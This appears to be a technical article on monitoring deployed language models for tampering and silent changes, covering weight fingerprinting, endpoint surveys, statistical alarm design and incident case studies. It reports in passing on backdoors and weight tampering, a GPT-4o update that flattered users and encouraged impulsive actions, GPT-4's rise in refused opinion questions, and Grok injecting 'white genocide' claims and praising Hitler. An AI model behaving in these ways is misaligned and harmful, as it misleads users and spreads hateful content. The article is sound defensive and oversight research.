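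Comparing the model's new answers with saved ones would have revealed the tampering without an answer key. A 33-point drop in the score means that at least 33 of every 100 answers changed from right to wrong. If each answer has a one-in-three chance of changing, the probability that all 20 saved answers in a probe set stay the same is about 1 in 3,000.

### Checking the weights directly

Anyone who has the weight file can check it for changes much more simply, using a cryptographic hash function. This function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The developer records the fingerprint when the model is finished and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the file can then recompute the fingerprint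 and check the signature with the matching public key.

Checking a model file against the developer's signature detects changes to the stored file better than any output statistic. The check has almost no false alarms, doesn't depend on the choice of prompts, and detects a one-step fine-tune as reliably as a complete replacement. It would also detect a backdoor added after the developer signed the file, without needing the trigger. It can't show whether the file was sound when the developer signed it.

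| Change | Fingerprint of the weight file | Output statistics on a probe set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or editing after signing | Always detects it | Often detect it, if the probes' answers change |
| Backdoor or false facts learned before signing | Misses it | Miss it, because the baseline has the same fault |
| Weights altered in memory after loading | Misses it | Can detect it, if the probes' answers change |
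| New system prompt, sampling setting or serving code | Misses it | Can detect it |
| Different model behind a hosted service | Customer can't run the check | Often detect it |

Signing more of the system closes some of these gaps. Microsoft says that attackers can tamper with a model's code as well as its weights, and recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first defence for the code. An operator can also fingerprint the system prompt and configuration files to catch unauthorised edits. This would not catch an authorised edit that turned out badly, so a rise in refusals or a change in answer entropy can still be the first sign of one.

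Rahaman and colleagues designed a check for weights in memory that works while the model is running. It hides error-correcting information in the weights, arranged according to a secret key, and tests the weights as the processor reads them. It flagged the tampering with Llama 3 8B and restored the score to 70.0 per cent. On a smaller model it detected and repaired the damage in all 20 trials, with no false alarms. Unlike a fingerprint, it can undo a change as well as report it. Tahmasivand and colleagues tested a similar check on random faults, using an exact comparison of internal values, but it can only detect changes.

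The hidden information also survived fine-tuning of two image classifiers at ordinary learning rates. This helps an owner who wants to keep training a protected model, but it suggests that the check would miss an unauthorised fine-tune that a plain fingerprint would detect. An owner worried about both memory faults and retraining by an insider would want both checks. A customer who can reach the model only through a provider's interface can run neither check and has to rely on the model's answers.

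## Live services and incident reports

A customer who can reach a model only through a provider's interface has to judge it by its answers. Researchers have tested more than 200 commercial endpoints this way and found dozens of unexplained differences and changes, but they could rarely learn the cause. In incident reports, companies often explain the cause in detail, but in most cases nobody seems to have been tracking the statistic that would have revealed the problem first.

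### Three surveys of commercial endpoints

Gao and colleagues compared text from commercial endpoints with text from the published weights of four Llama models. Chauvin and colleagues compared each endpoint's behaviour with its past behaviour. They first used logprobs and later used border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely first output tokens are tied.

| Survey | Endpoints | Rule for flagging | Flagged | Confirmed |
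|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text, summer 2024 | 31 | Text differs from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights in at least half of ten repeated tests | 11 endpoints | None reported |
| Logprobs, 2025 | 189, for 42.8 endpoint-years in total | Statistic is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean | 37 changes on 29 endpoints | None |
| Border inputs, early 2026 | 53, for 23 days | Mean total variation stays below 0.5 for at least four days, then above it for at least four | 8 endpoints | 1, by a public changelog |

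In the Llama survey, all four Perplexity endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The false-alarm rate was 1 per cent, split across three sets of prompts. Some endpoints failed on only some of these sets. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming problems and chat requests, and Amazon's Llama 3 8B failed only on chat requests.

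Failing this test means only that an endpoint's answers differ from those of the published weights. Fireworks had disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses a stored reply when a new prompt resembles an old one. Caching could make repeated answers more common even with the original weights. Together AI had disclosed quantisation, yet its endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, and say that the company did not see the results before publication.

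Perplexity's answers are the clearest sign in the survey that counting repeated answers could work on a live service. For a passage about a book of interviews, the researchers print three continuations from the full-precision weights and three from Perplexity. Two of the full-precision continuations name a publisher and year, and they disagree. All three from Perplexity name St. Martin's Press, 1988. The full texts all differ, so exact matching would find no repeats, but extracting the years and counting them would. The researchers conclude that Perplexity's answers had lower entropy. A lower temperature than they requested would have this effect, but they did not establish the cause.

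*AgentProv* (2026) warns that comparing text can lead to false accusations that a provider has substituted a model, because providers add their own system prompts. It proposes monitoring which software tool a model calls, since small edits to the prompt rarely change that choice. A tool choice is a short answer from a fixed list, so its answer entropy and collision rate should be easy to measure. But a check that is insensitive to the system prompt could also miss harmful edits, such as those behind Grok's three incidents in 2025.

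### What the alarm rules left out

The logprob monitor sent each endpoint the same one-letter prompt every hour and measured the average size of the change in the tokens' logprobs between the previous 24 readings and the latest 24. A value of 1.0 means that a typical one of these tokens became about 2.7 times more or less likely. Chauvin and colleagues chose a strict rule for raising alarms on live endpoints because they could not check which alarms were right. It probably missed many smaller changes, since the same statistic could detect a single step of fine-tuning in laboratory tests.

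Even with this rule, the 37 alarms represent fewer than 37 separate events. Two came from free endpoints whose paid versions also changed. In another case, at the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial edit to the software that splits text into tokens.

The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

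Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, even though the published weights, which anyone can download, don't change. Providers other than OpenAI and xAI had more suspected changes partly because more of their endpoints were monitored, but their rate was also higher. These eight providers had 36 in 33.1 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint-year, while OpenAI and xAI together had one in 9.7. Among the eight, rates ranged from zero at Hyperbolic to 2.2 per endpoint-year at Fireworks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which describes another continuous monitor, also reports large differences in stability between providers of the same model.

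The border-input survey found changes at a higher rate, about 2.4 per endpoint-year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the surveys covered different endpoints at different times and used different rules. The monitor ran once a day, with the same settings as in the laboratory tests. The researchers set the threshold at a total variation of about 0.5 because the variation reaches that level when a tie between two tokens breaks completely.

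In the confirmed case, the provider replaced the model completely. According to its changelog, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter model on 29 January. The changelog also lists a redirect from one version of DeepSeek-V3 to a later one on 23 January. The monitor flagged the older DeepSeek-V3 version at two other providers, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and the researchers suggest that they may have made a similar swap.

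Requiring four days on each side of a change filters out brief incidents as well as brief fluctuations. Two of Grok's prompt changes in 2025 caused public trouble within hours. A monitor that samples once a day and waits four days for confirmation would not have reported them, even with access to the affected chatbot.

Monitoring also depends on what providers allow. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, although its own interface still accepted requests for one. This minimum removes much of the cost advantage of a test that needs only one token.

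### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of a live service over time, predates these surveys. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered the versions under separate dates, so the changes between them were not silent corruption. The study covered only two versions of each model, so it can't show how early a statistic would give warning, but it did measure several statistics on the same pair of versions.

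Refusal rates changed between March and June. The researchers asked 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 per cent of them in March and 5 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 2 to 8 per cent. On 1,506 questions from public opinion surveys, the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6 to 22.1 per cent. In one June example, it declined on the grounds that it had no personal opinions.

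GPT-4's accuracy on questions from a US medical licensing exam fell much less, from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent. An alarm on the refusal rate would have gone off much more easily than one on medical accuracy. But a refusal alarm would not have been evidence of damage, because OpenAI may well have wanted the model to stop giving opinions. The researchers suggest that a stronger safety layer explains the result on sensitive questions.

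The opinion survey also provides a baseline for counting changed answers. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both months, but 27 per cent of its answers changed between versions. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8 per cent of the March answers and 7.0 per cent of the June answers differed. Even at the low temperature of 0.1, an alarm on changed answers would therefore have needed a threshold above 7 per cent.

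Task metrics can also give false alarms. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52 to 70 per cent. A customer whose software ran the code directly would have had a real problem, but the model had not become worse at programming.

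### The prime-number test

The study's most famous result came from a test on prime numbers. In the first version of the study, the researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. GPT-4's accuracy on this test collapsed between March and June, and many readers took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller whole numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argued that neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime, and that the update had changed the model's default guess but not reduced its ability.

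Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 randomly chosen composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. In June it called 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite, so it correctly identified nearly all the composites but only about 2 per cent of the primes.

The two tests used different composites, which may explain why the March score of 84 per cent seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30 so that a model could not identify composites from the last digit. The revised test used numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67 per cent of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67 per cent of the composites right, for a total score of about 84 per cent.

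This match doesn't prove that the March version worked that way. Chen and colleagues read eight of its replies and found the reasoning mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model listed possible divisors without dividing by them. Either way, a score of 84 per cent on these questions is weak evidence that the model could test for primes.

### What an answer count would have revealed

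We can count how often a model answers "prime" without knowing which numbers are prime. The table below shows this count for the three sets of questions, pooling one answer per question. The March figures in the last row are limits calculated from the accuracy, assuming that every reply gave one of the two answers.

| Questions | Accuracy, March → June | Share answering "prime", March → June | Entropy of the pooled answers, March → June |
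|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | Nearly 100% → about 2% | Nearly 100% → about 2% | Near zero both times |
| Primes and composites with no small factors | About 50% both times | Nearly 100% → nearly 0% | Near zero both times |
| Primes and random composites | 84.0% → 51.1% | 34–66% → 1.3% | At least 0.92 bits → 0.10 bits |

In the second row, the answers almost completely reverse, but accuracy doesn't show it because the gains on composites cancel the losses on primes. Entropy doesn't show it either. The number of "prime" answers shows the change in all three rows.

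Entropy works well as a warning sign when the test uses random composites. The pooled collision rate, which is the chance that answers to two different questions match, also rises from at most 0.55 to 0.97. A developer who knew only that the questions were a mixture would have seen in June that the model was giving nearly the same answer to everything.

Chen and colleagues saw the same thing on a harder task, counting the "happy numbers" in a given interval. These numbers are defined by a rule about the squares of their digits. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent, and in June the model answered "one" most of the time.

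Reply length was an even simpler signal. The prompts asked the model to reason step by step, and the June version mostly didn't follow that instruction. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 on the prime-number questions, and from 2,164 to 10 on the happy-number questions. Measuring length takes one answer per question and no answer key. It also points towards the cause, since the replies were shorter because the model had stopped writing out its reasoning.

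### Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with its Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces a month of complaints to three separate changes.

1. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
2. On 26 March it began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have done this once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
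3. On 16 April it added a prompt instruction that limited the length of replies. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The second change made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, because it no longer had a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Users noticed the problems, but Anthropic could not at first reproduce them in internal use or evaluations. Two unrelated internal experiments made this harder, and one of them hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

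This bug affected only sessions that resumed after a long break, so a fixed list of single questions could not have caught it. In this respect it resembles a backdoor triggered by an hour of inactivity. The collision rate would not have helped either, because the repetition happened within a session. A better measure would have been how often the model repeated its own actions in the same session.

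To reveal the bug, the rate of repeated actions would also have had to be calculated separately for resumed sessions. Suppose the bug affected 5 per cent of sessions and doubled their rate of repeated actions from 4 to 8 per cent. The overall rate would rise only from 4.0 to 4.2 per cent, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. Anthropic says the three changes affected different slices of traffic at different times and so looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

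The server logs may have contained a clearer signal. The deletions stopped the system from reusing stored calculations from earlier in the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster. The share of text the system could reuse should have fallen as soon as the bug took effect. The report doesn't say whether anyone was monitoring that figure.

An output statistic would have added little for the other two changes. Anthropic wanted less reasoning and shorter replies, so an alarm on length would only have confirmed that the changes worked. The company needed to know how much they reduced quality. Its tests had already found slightly lower performance at medium effort, and it accepted the trade-off. The length limit passed several weeks of testing because the first set of tests was too narrow. A task metric revealed the harm only when Anthropic removed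 lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so an outside monitor like the one Chauvin and colleagues built would not have detected them.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Grok answers questions in public posts on X. In February 2025, an edit to its system prompt briefly stopped it from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed its culture.

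General statistics would almost certainly not have revealed this edit, because it concerned a single topic. Asking the model who spreads misinformation would have revealed it, if the monitor compared the names in the answers as well as their entropy.

The edit in May affected far more answers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 am on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered the question and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

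This is a rare public case in which an output statistic could have changed while accuracy stayed the same. A benchmark that extracted the baseball figures might have marked the reply correct, and the answer entropy of those figures might not have changed. But replies to unrelated questions suddenly shared a phrase. If one reply in ten contained it, a set of 50 unrelated questions would have had a 99.5 per cent chance of catching it at least once.

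There is little sign that xAI was measuring this at the time. According to DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, X users were the first to spot both the February and the May changes. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that after the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its review of edits and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Checking the live prompt against a fingerprint of the approved one would have revealed either edit at once.

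Researchers could still measure the May incident from public data. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot in conversations, collected a random sample of 169,137 prompts and replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, an average of about 2,000 a day or 85 an hour. Counting the phrase in each hour of the sample would show how quickly an alarm could have sounded and how often the phrase appeared on ordinary days.

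In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an update at about 11 pm on 7 July brought old instructions back into use. The company noticed the bad replies the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours. xAI then tested the instructions separately to find the harmful ones. These included instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people.

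The refusal rate is the obvious statistic to track here, because xAI says the instructions made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused. Since the effect depended on those earlier posts, testing Grok with isolated harmful requests might have shown little change in the rate, while placing the same requests in a hostile thread would probably have shown a large one. An hourly test using hostile threads could have run several times before morning.

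The logprob alarm would have been slower. It averages 24 hourly readings, so a 16-hour change can fill at most two-thirds of them. The change would have to shift the logprobs by at least 1.5 on average to push the statistic above 1.0. The edits applied to the bot on X, so a monitor of xAI's API would probably have detected no change.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

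OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch checks measured sycophancy.

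Such a check would not have needed correct answers. Testers could write pairs of prompts that differ only in the opinion the user expresses, and count how often the model agrees. A model with a stable view should agree with one prompt in each pair and disagree with the other. The more sycophantic a model becomes, the more often it agrees with both, and its pooled answers collapse towards "agree", much as GPT-4's answers about prime numbers collapsed towards "composite". OpenAI could have run this test on the finished update before anyone outside the company used it.

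The refusal rate and ordinary answer entropy offer no such obvious signal, because a model can flatter people in varied language without refusing more or less often. The update had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings from the advance trial then misleadingly made the updated model look like an improvement.

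### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the closest match to an alarm based on repetition. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company investigated the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

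OpenAI contrasts this with faults that show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike during training. Here the word count changed without either of those warnings. The cause was a real fault in training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for a playful "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, that reward favoured answers that mentioned the creatures. The model then began to mention them in answers written without the Nerdy setting too.

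As with the Claude Code bug, the change was concentrated in a small part of the traffic. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Counting words separately for each personality would have made the source clear much sooner than one overall count.

Answer entropy and the collision rate would not have helped with replies this long, and a small probe set would probably have missed the change too. Suppose "goblin" originally appeared in one reply in 10,000. After a 175 per cent rise, it would appear an average of 0.3 times in 1,000 replies, so most samples of that size would not contain it. In 100,000 replies, the average would rise from 10 to about 28, which is hard to miss. Live traffic therefore works better here than a fixed list of questions, though someone who doesn't know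 which word to look for has to test thousands of words and will get some false alarms.

OpenAI had early warning from the word count but made little use of it. In November, the mentions of goblins did not look especially alarming. By March 2026, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, they had become much more common in GPT-5.4, and a second investigation had linked them to that personality. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the root cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often.

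## False alarms: what they cost and how to limit them

Any check that runs often enough will sometimes raise an alarm by chance. Real changes to a model are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones.

### The base-rate problem

A monitor that tests one endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. In their logprob survey, Chauvin and colleagues found about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint-year. If that is the true rate and the monitor detects every change, the results depend on the false-alarm rate as follows:

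| False-alarm rate per test | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 438 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 88 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 8.8 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 50% |
| 1 in 87,600 | 0.1 | 90% |

The 5 per cent level that most experiments use is far too high for hourly monitoring. Even at 0.1 per cent, nine alarms in ten are false, and a more powerful test wouldn't help because the table already assumes perfect detection. Limiting false alarms to one in ten years requires a rate of about 1 in 90,000 tests. Testing less often is simpler. A daily test at 0.1 per cent gives a false alarm about once in three years, but a change may go unnoticed for a day.

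The table overstates the work of investigating false alarms if successive tests share data. The 24-reading windows in the logprob survey overlap from one hour to the next, so one odd reading affects the comparison for two days. False alarms therefore come in clusters, and an operator can investigate each cluster once.

It is hard to know whether a monitor has such a low false-alarm rate. If its statistic follows a normal distribution, a threshold of 4.2 standard deviations above the mean gives a false-alarm rate of 1 in 87,600. Chauvin and colleagues required 12 standard deviations, which a normal statistic would practically never reach by chance. But if nothing is known about the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the chance of a false alarm at that threshold is at most 1/(1 + 12²), or 0.7 per cent, which would allow 60 false alarms a year.

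Only a long record of an unaltered model can settle the matter. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gives the calculation. If a monitor raises no alarm in *n* independent clean trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its false-alarm rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If no false alarms occur, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is 78 per cent after two trials and 22 per cent after 12. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 87,600, with the same confidence, takes about 262,000 clean tests without an alarm. That is 30 years of hourly tests on one endpoint, or one year on 30 endpoints that behave alike.

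Permutation tests are also limited by the number of ways to divide the samples. With ten samples from each period, there are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 samples into two groups of ten. Swapping the groups doesn't change the distance between them, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 92,378. A test with ten samples per period can therefore meet the ten-year standard only if the real division gives the largest distance.

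### Misfires from small samples

Small samples can cause many false alarms on border inputs. If two tokens are exactly tied, three samples from an unaltered model all agree a quarter of the time. A rule that raised an alarm whenever one such prompt gave three identical tokens would produce about 91 false alarms a year if run daily and 2,190 if run hourly.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general limit for the rule that raises an alarm when a token appears in one sample and not the other. With *k* equally likely tokens, the chance that *n* samples miss at least one of them is at most

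$$M(n)=\frac{(k-1)^n}{k^{n-1}}.$$

The false-alarm rate can't exceed *M* for the baseline plus *M* for the new samples, where *M* is the chance that a set of samples misses at least one of the tied tokens. With two tied tokens, *M* is negligible for 50 baseline samples and one quarter for three new ones. Three-way ties are worse, because three samples miss at least one of the tokens 78 per cent of the time. With a single two-way tie, it takes 18 new samples to get the rate below 1 in 87,600.

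Spreading the samples over several prompts works better. With five two-way ties and three samples of each, a rule that requires unanimous answers on all five prompts gives a false alarm only once in 1,024 tests. But if a change breaks four of the ties and leaves the fifth intact, this rule misses it in three tests out of four, because the fifth prompt gives unanimous answers only a quarter of the time. Requiring unanimous answers on at least four prompts catches that change every time, but raises the false-alarm rate to 1 in 64.

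Chauvin and colleagues average the total variation over the prompts, which avoids having to choose between these rules. They found that ten samples from each of five prompts worked better than 50 samples from one prompt. More samples from one prompt can't reveal a change that doesn't affect that prompt's answers.

### Waiting for confirmation

Another way to reduce false alarms is to act only when several tests in a row give an alarm. An hourly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate gives about 438 false alarms a year, but three in a row only about once a year. Waiting for three alarms also delays detection. If the test has 80 per cent power, it takes an average of 4.8 hours to confirm a lasting change, compared with 1.25 hours when a single alarm is enough.

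This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. They are not independent if their windows overlap, or if they share a baseline that is unrepresentative by chance, which makes every later test more likely to raise a false alarm. The baseline sample should therefore be much larger than the later samples, as it is for border inputs.

Waiting for several alarms in a row works badly for faults that come and go. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If each hourly test has a 16 per cent chance of reaching a faulty server, and always detects the fault when it does, the first alarm comes after about six hours on average, but three in a row take an average of about 12 days.

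### Control charts

A control chart adds up evidence over time, so it doesn't need an unbroken run of alarms. One of the most widely used is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying it on logprobs. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring groups of AI agents, writes it as

$$S_t=\max\{0,\;S_{t-1}+Z_t-\mu_0-\delta\}.$$

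Here *Z*ₜ is the latest reading, *μ*₀ is its normal average and *δ* is an allowance for small fluctuations. The chart raises an alarm when the score *S*ₜ reaches a threshold. For example, if a collision rate normally averages 0.46 and the allowance is 0.01, readings of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.50 add 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, bringing the score from zero to 0.06. An ordinary reading of 0.46 then lowers the score by 0.01. This version detects only rises, so a monitor of repeated answers needs a second chart for falls.

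The next table compares a CUSUM with a plain threshold when both average one false alarm in 87,600 tests. The table uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed readings. The CUSUM has an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of about 9.5 standard deviations.

| Lasting shift in the average reading | Tests to detection, plain threshold | Tests to detection, CUSUM |
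|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1,600 | 19 |
| 2 standard deviations | 79 | 7 |
| 4 standard deviations | 2.5 | 3 |

With hourly tests, a plain threshold takes ten weeks to detect the smallest of these shifts, while a CUSUM takes less than a day. The CUSUM has no advantage for a large, sudden change, such as a model swap. Real readings may also depend on earlier ones, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a monitor of conversations should look for changes in that dependence.

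Improving the statistic being monitored can matter more than improving the control chart applied to it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies how to detect the point where a model's text starts to contain invented claims. Adding a CUSUM to an existing score shortened the average detection delay by 4.5 tokens, while replacing a simple score with a better one had already shortened it by 12.9.

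*KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict clinical risk, tested the effect of a stricter CUSUM threshold. Over 48 runs, doubling the threshold from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. Detections fell only from 41 to 38, and the median delay rose from zero to two time windows. However, all 59 false alarms came from 11 of the runs, so the same threshold worked much worse on some data than on others. Even at the strictest setting, false alarms came every 52 windows on average, which would be once a year for a weekly test.

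### When the baseline is already going wrong

Şenol tested CUSUM and four other detectors on 100-turn conversations in which a language model had to keep track of budgets, stock or similar records. Accuracy collapsed as the conversation grew, apparently because the model kept building on its own earlier mistakes, and Şenol asked whether label-free measures gave any warning. The model never changed, so this was not silent corruption.

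GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61 per cent in the first five turns to 8 per cent in the last 20, but agreement among its repeated answers fell only from 0.79 to 0.64. Between turns 6 and 15, agreement rose while accuracy halved. The wording of its replies also became more alike. An alarm triggered by more varied answers would have missed the worst of the decline.

The detectors also had no healthy baseline, because accuracy dropped within the first 20 turns even in the conversations that were supposed to show normal behaviour. For most settings of the detectors that monitored accuracy itself, no threshold kept false alarms to 5 per cent. An operator who starts monitoring a model after the damage has begun could have the same problem.

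In a second version of the experiment, the model got a correct summary of the records at each turn, which prevented the collapse. Şenol then made the questions harder partway through some conversations. An alarm based on the coherence of the model's reasoning, with rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, detected 11 of 18 such changes for Llama 3 70B and 16 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. In the 12 conversations where the difficulty stayed the same, it also went off 6 times for Llama and 3 times for Gemma. A threshold that works for one model needs to be rechecked before use on another.

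### Tests that allow constant checking

Anyone who repeats an ordinary 5 per cent test until it raises an alarm will eventually get one, even if nothing is wrong with the model. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's lifetime. One way to build them is to treat the evidence as a gambler's winnings.

If an unaltered model answers a prompt with A or B equally often, a tester can check for changes by placing imaginary bets on the answers. The tester starts with $1 and bets 40 per cent of the current money on A each time. An A multiplies the money by 1.4, and a B by 0.6. These average to 1, so the tester has no expected gain if the model is unaltered. By Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore look after every answer and raise an alarm at $20, with a lifetime false-alarm risk of at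 most 5 per cent. If an altered model always answers A, the money passes $20 after nine answers. For a lifetime risk of at most 1 in 1,000, the alarm level is $1,000 and detection takes 21 answers.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to scores for toxic language. A small neural network learns from earlier replies how to bet on the difference between the old and new models. The researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and tested ten saved copies of each. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama 3 8B copies closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared unaltered models with themselves, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. They ran that comparison only 24 times per model, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence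 than the experiment.

However, a gambler who keeps betting before the model changes tends to lose money, which delays detection later. After 100 answers from the unaltered model in the example, the typical balance is about $0.00016. If the model then starts answering only A, detection takes 35 answers instead of nine. A CUSUM avoids this delay because its score can't fall below zero, but it is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

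Sequential tests can still be competitive in practice. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) monitors a document-retrieval system's miss rate over 5,000 queries. Its sequential test detected harmful changes about as often as a CUSUM given the size of the change in advance, except when the change was close to the permitted limit.

### Many statistics and many looks

An operator who tracks answer entropy, the collision rate and the refusal rate runs three tests at each check, and any of them can raise a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, at least one raises a false alarm 14 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. It is stricter than necessary when the statistics move together, as entropy and the collision rate usually do.

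Correcting for multiple tests can require only a small increase in the alarm threshold. Tracking three statistics in 20 categories of question gives 60 series and 525,600 hourly tests a year. If readings are normally distributed, keeping the total to one false alarm in ten years raises the threshold from 4.2 standard deviations for a single series to 5.1 for all 60.

It costs more when each reading is already noisy. Şenol calculates the smallest fall in accuracy that a simple threshold can detect, where *W* is the number of turns in the window and *m* the number of conversations pooled together:

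$$\text{smallest fall}=\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sigma_0+z_{\beta}\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

Here *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result before and after the fall, and the *z* values come from the normal distribution for a false-alarm rate *α* and power *β*. With 80 per cent accuracy, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 80 per cent power, one 20-turn conversation can reveal only a fall of 24 points or more. Dividing the 5 per cent across 67 successive checks raises this minimum to 38 points. Pooling 18 conversations reduces the two minimums to 5 and 9 points, so collecting more data for each check helps much more than checking less often.

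### Harmless changes that set off alarms

The methods so far limit alarms caused by chance, but not alarms that correctly detect a harmless change. Those alarms aren't false in the statistical sense, yet they take just as long to investigate.

**Server load.** A healthy model's text can vary even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

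Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total and so change the model's reply. The order depends on how many requests the server processes together, and therefore on how busy it is. In this experiment, an alarm that compared whole replies with saved ones would have gone off more than 92 per cent of the time, while one that compared only the first 100 tokens would never have gone off. This is another reason to use short answers and to record a baseline at both busy and quiet times.

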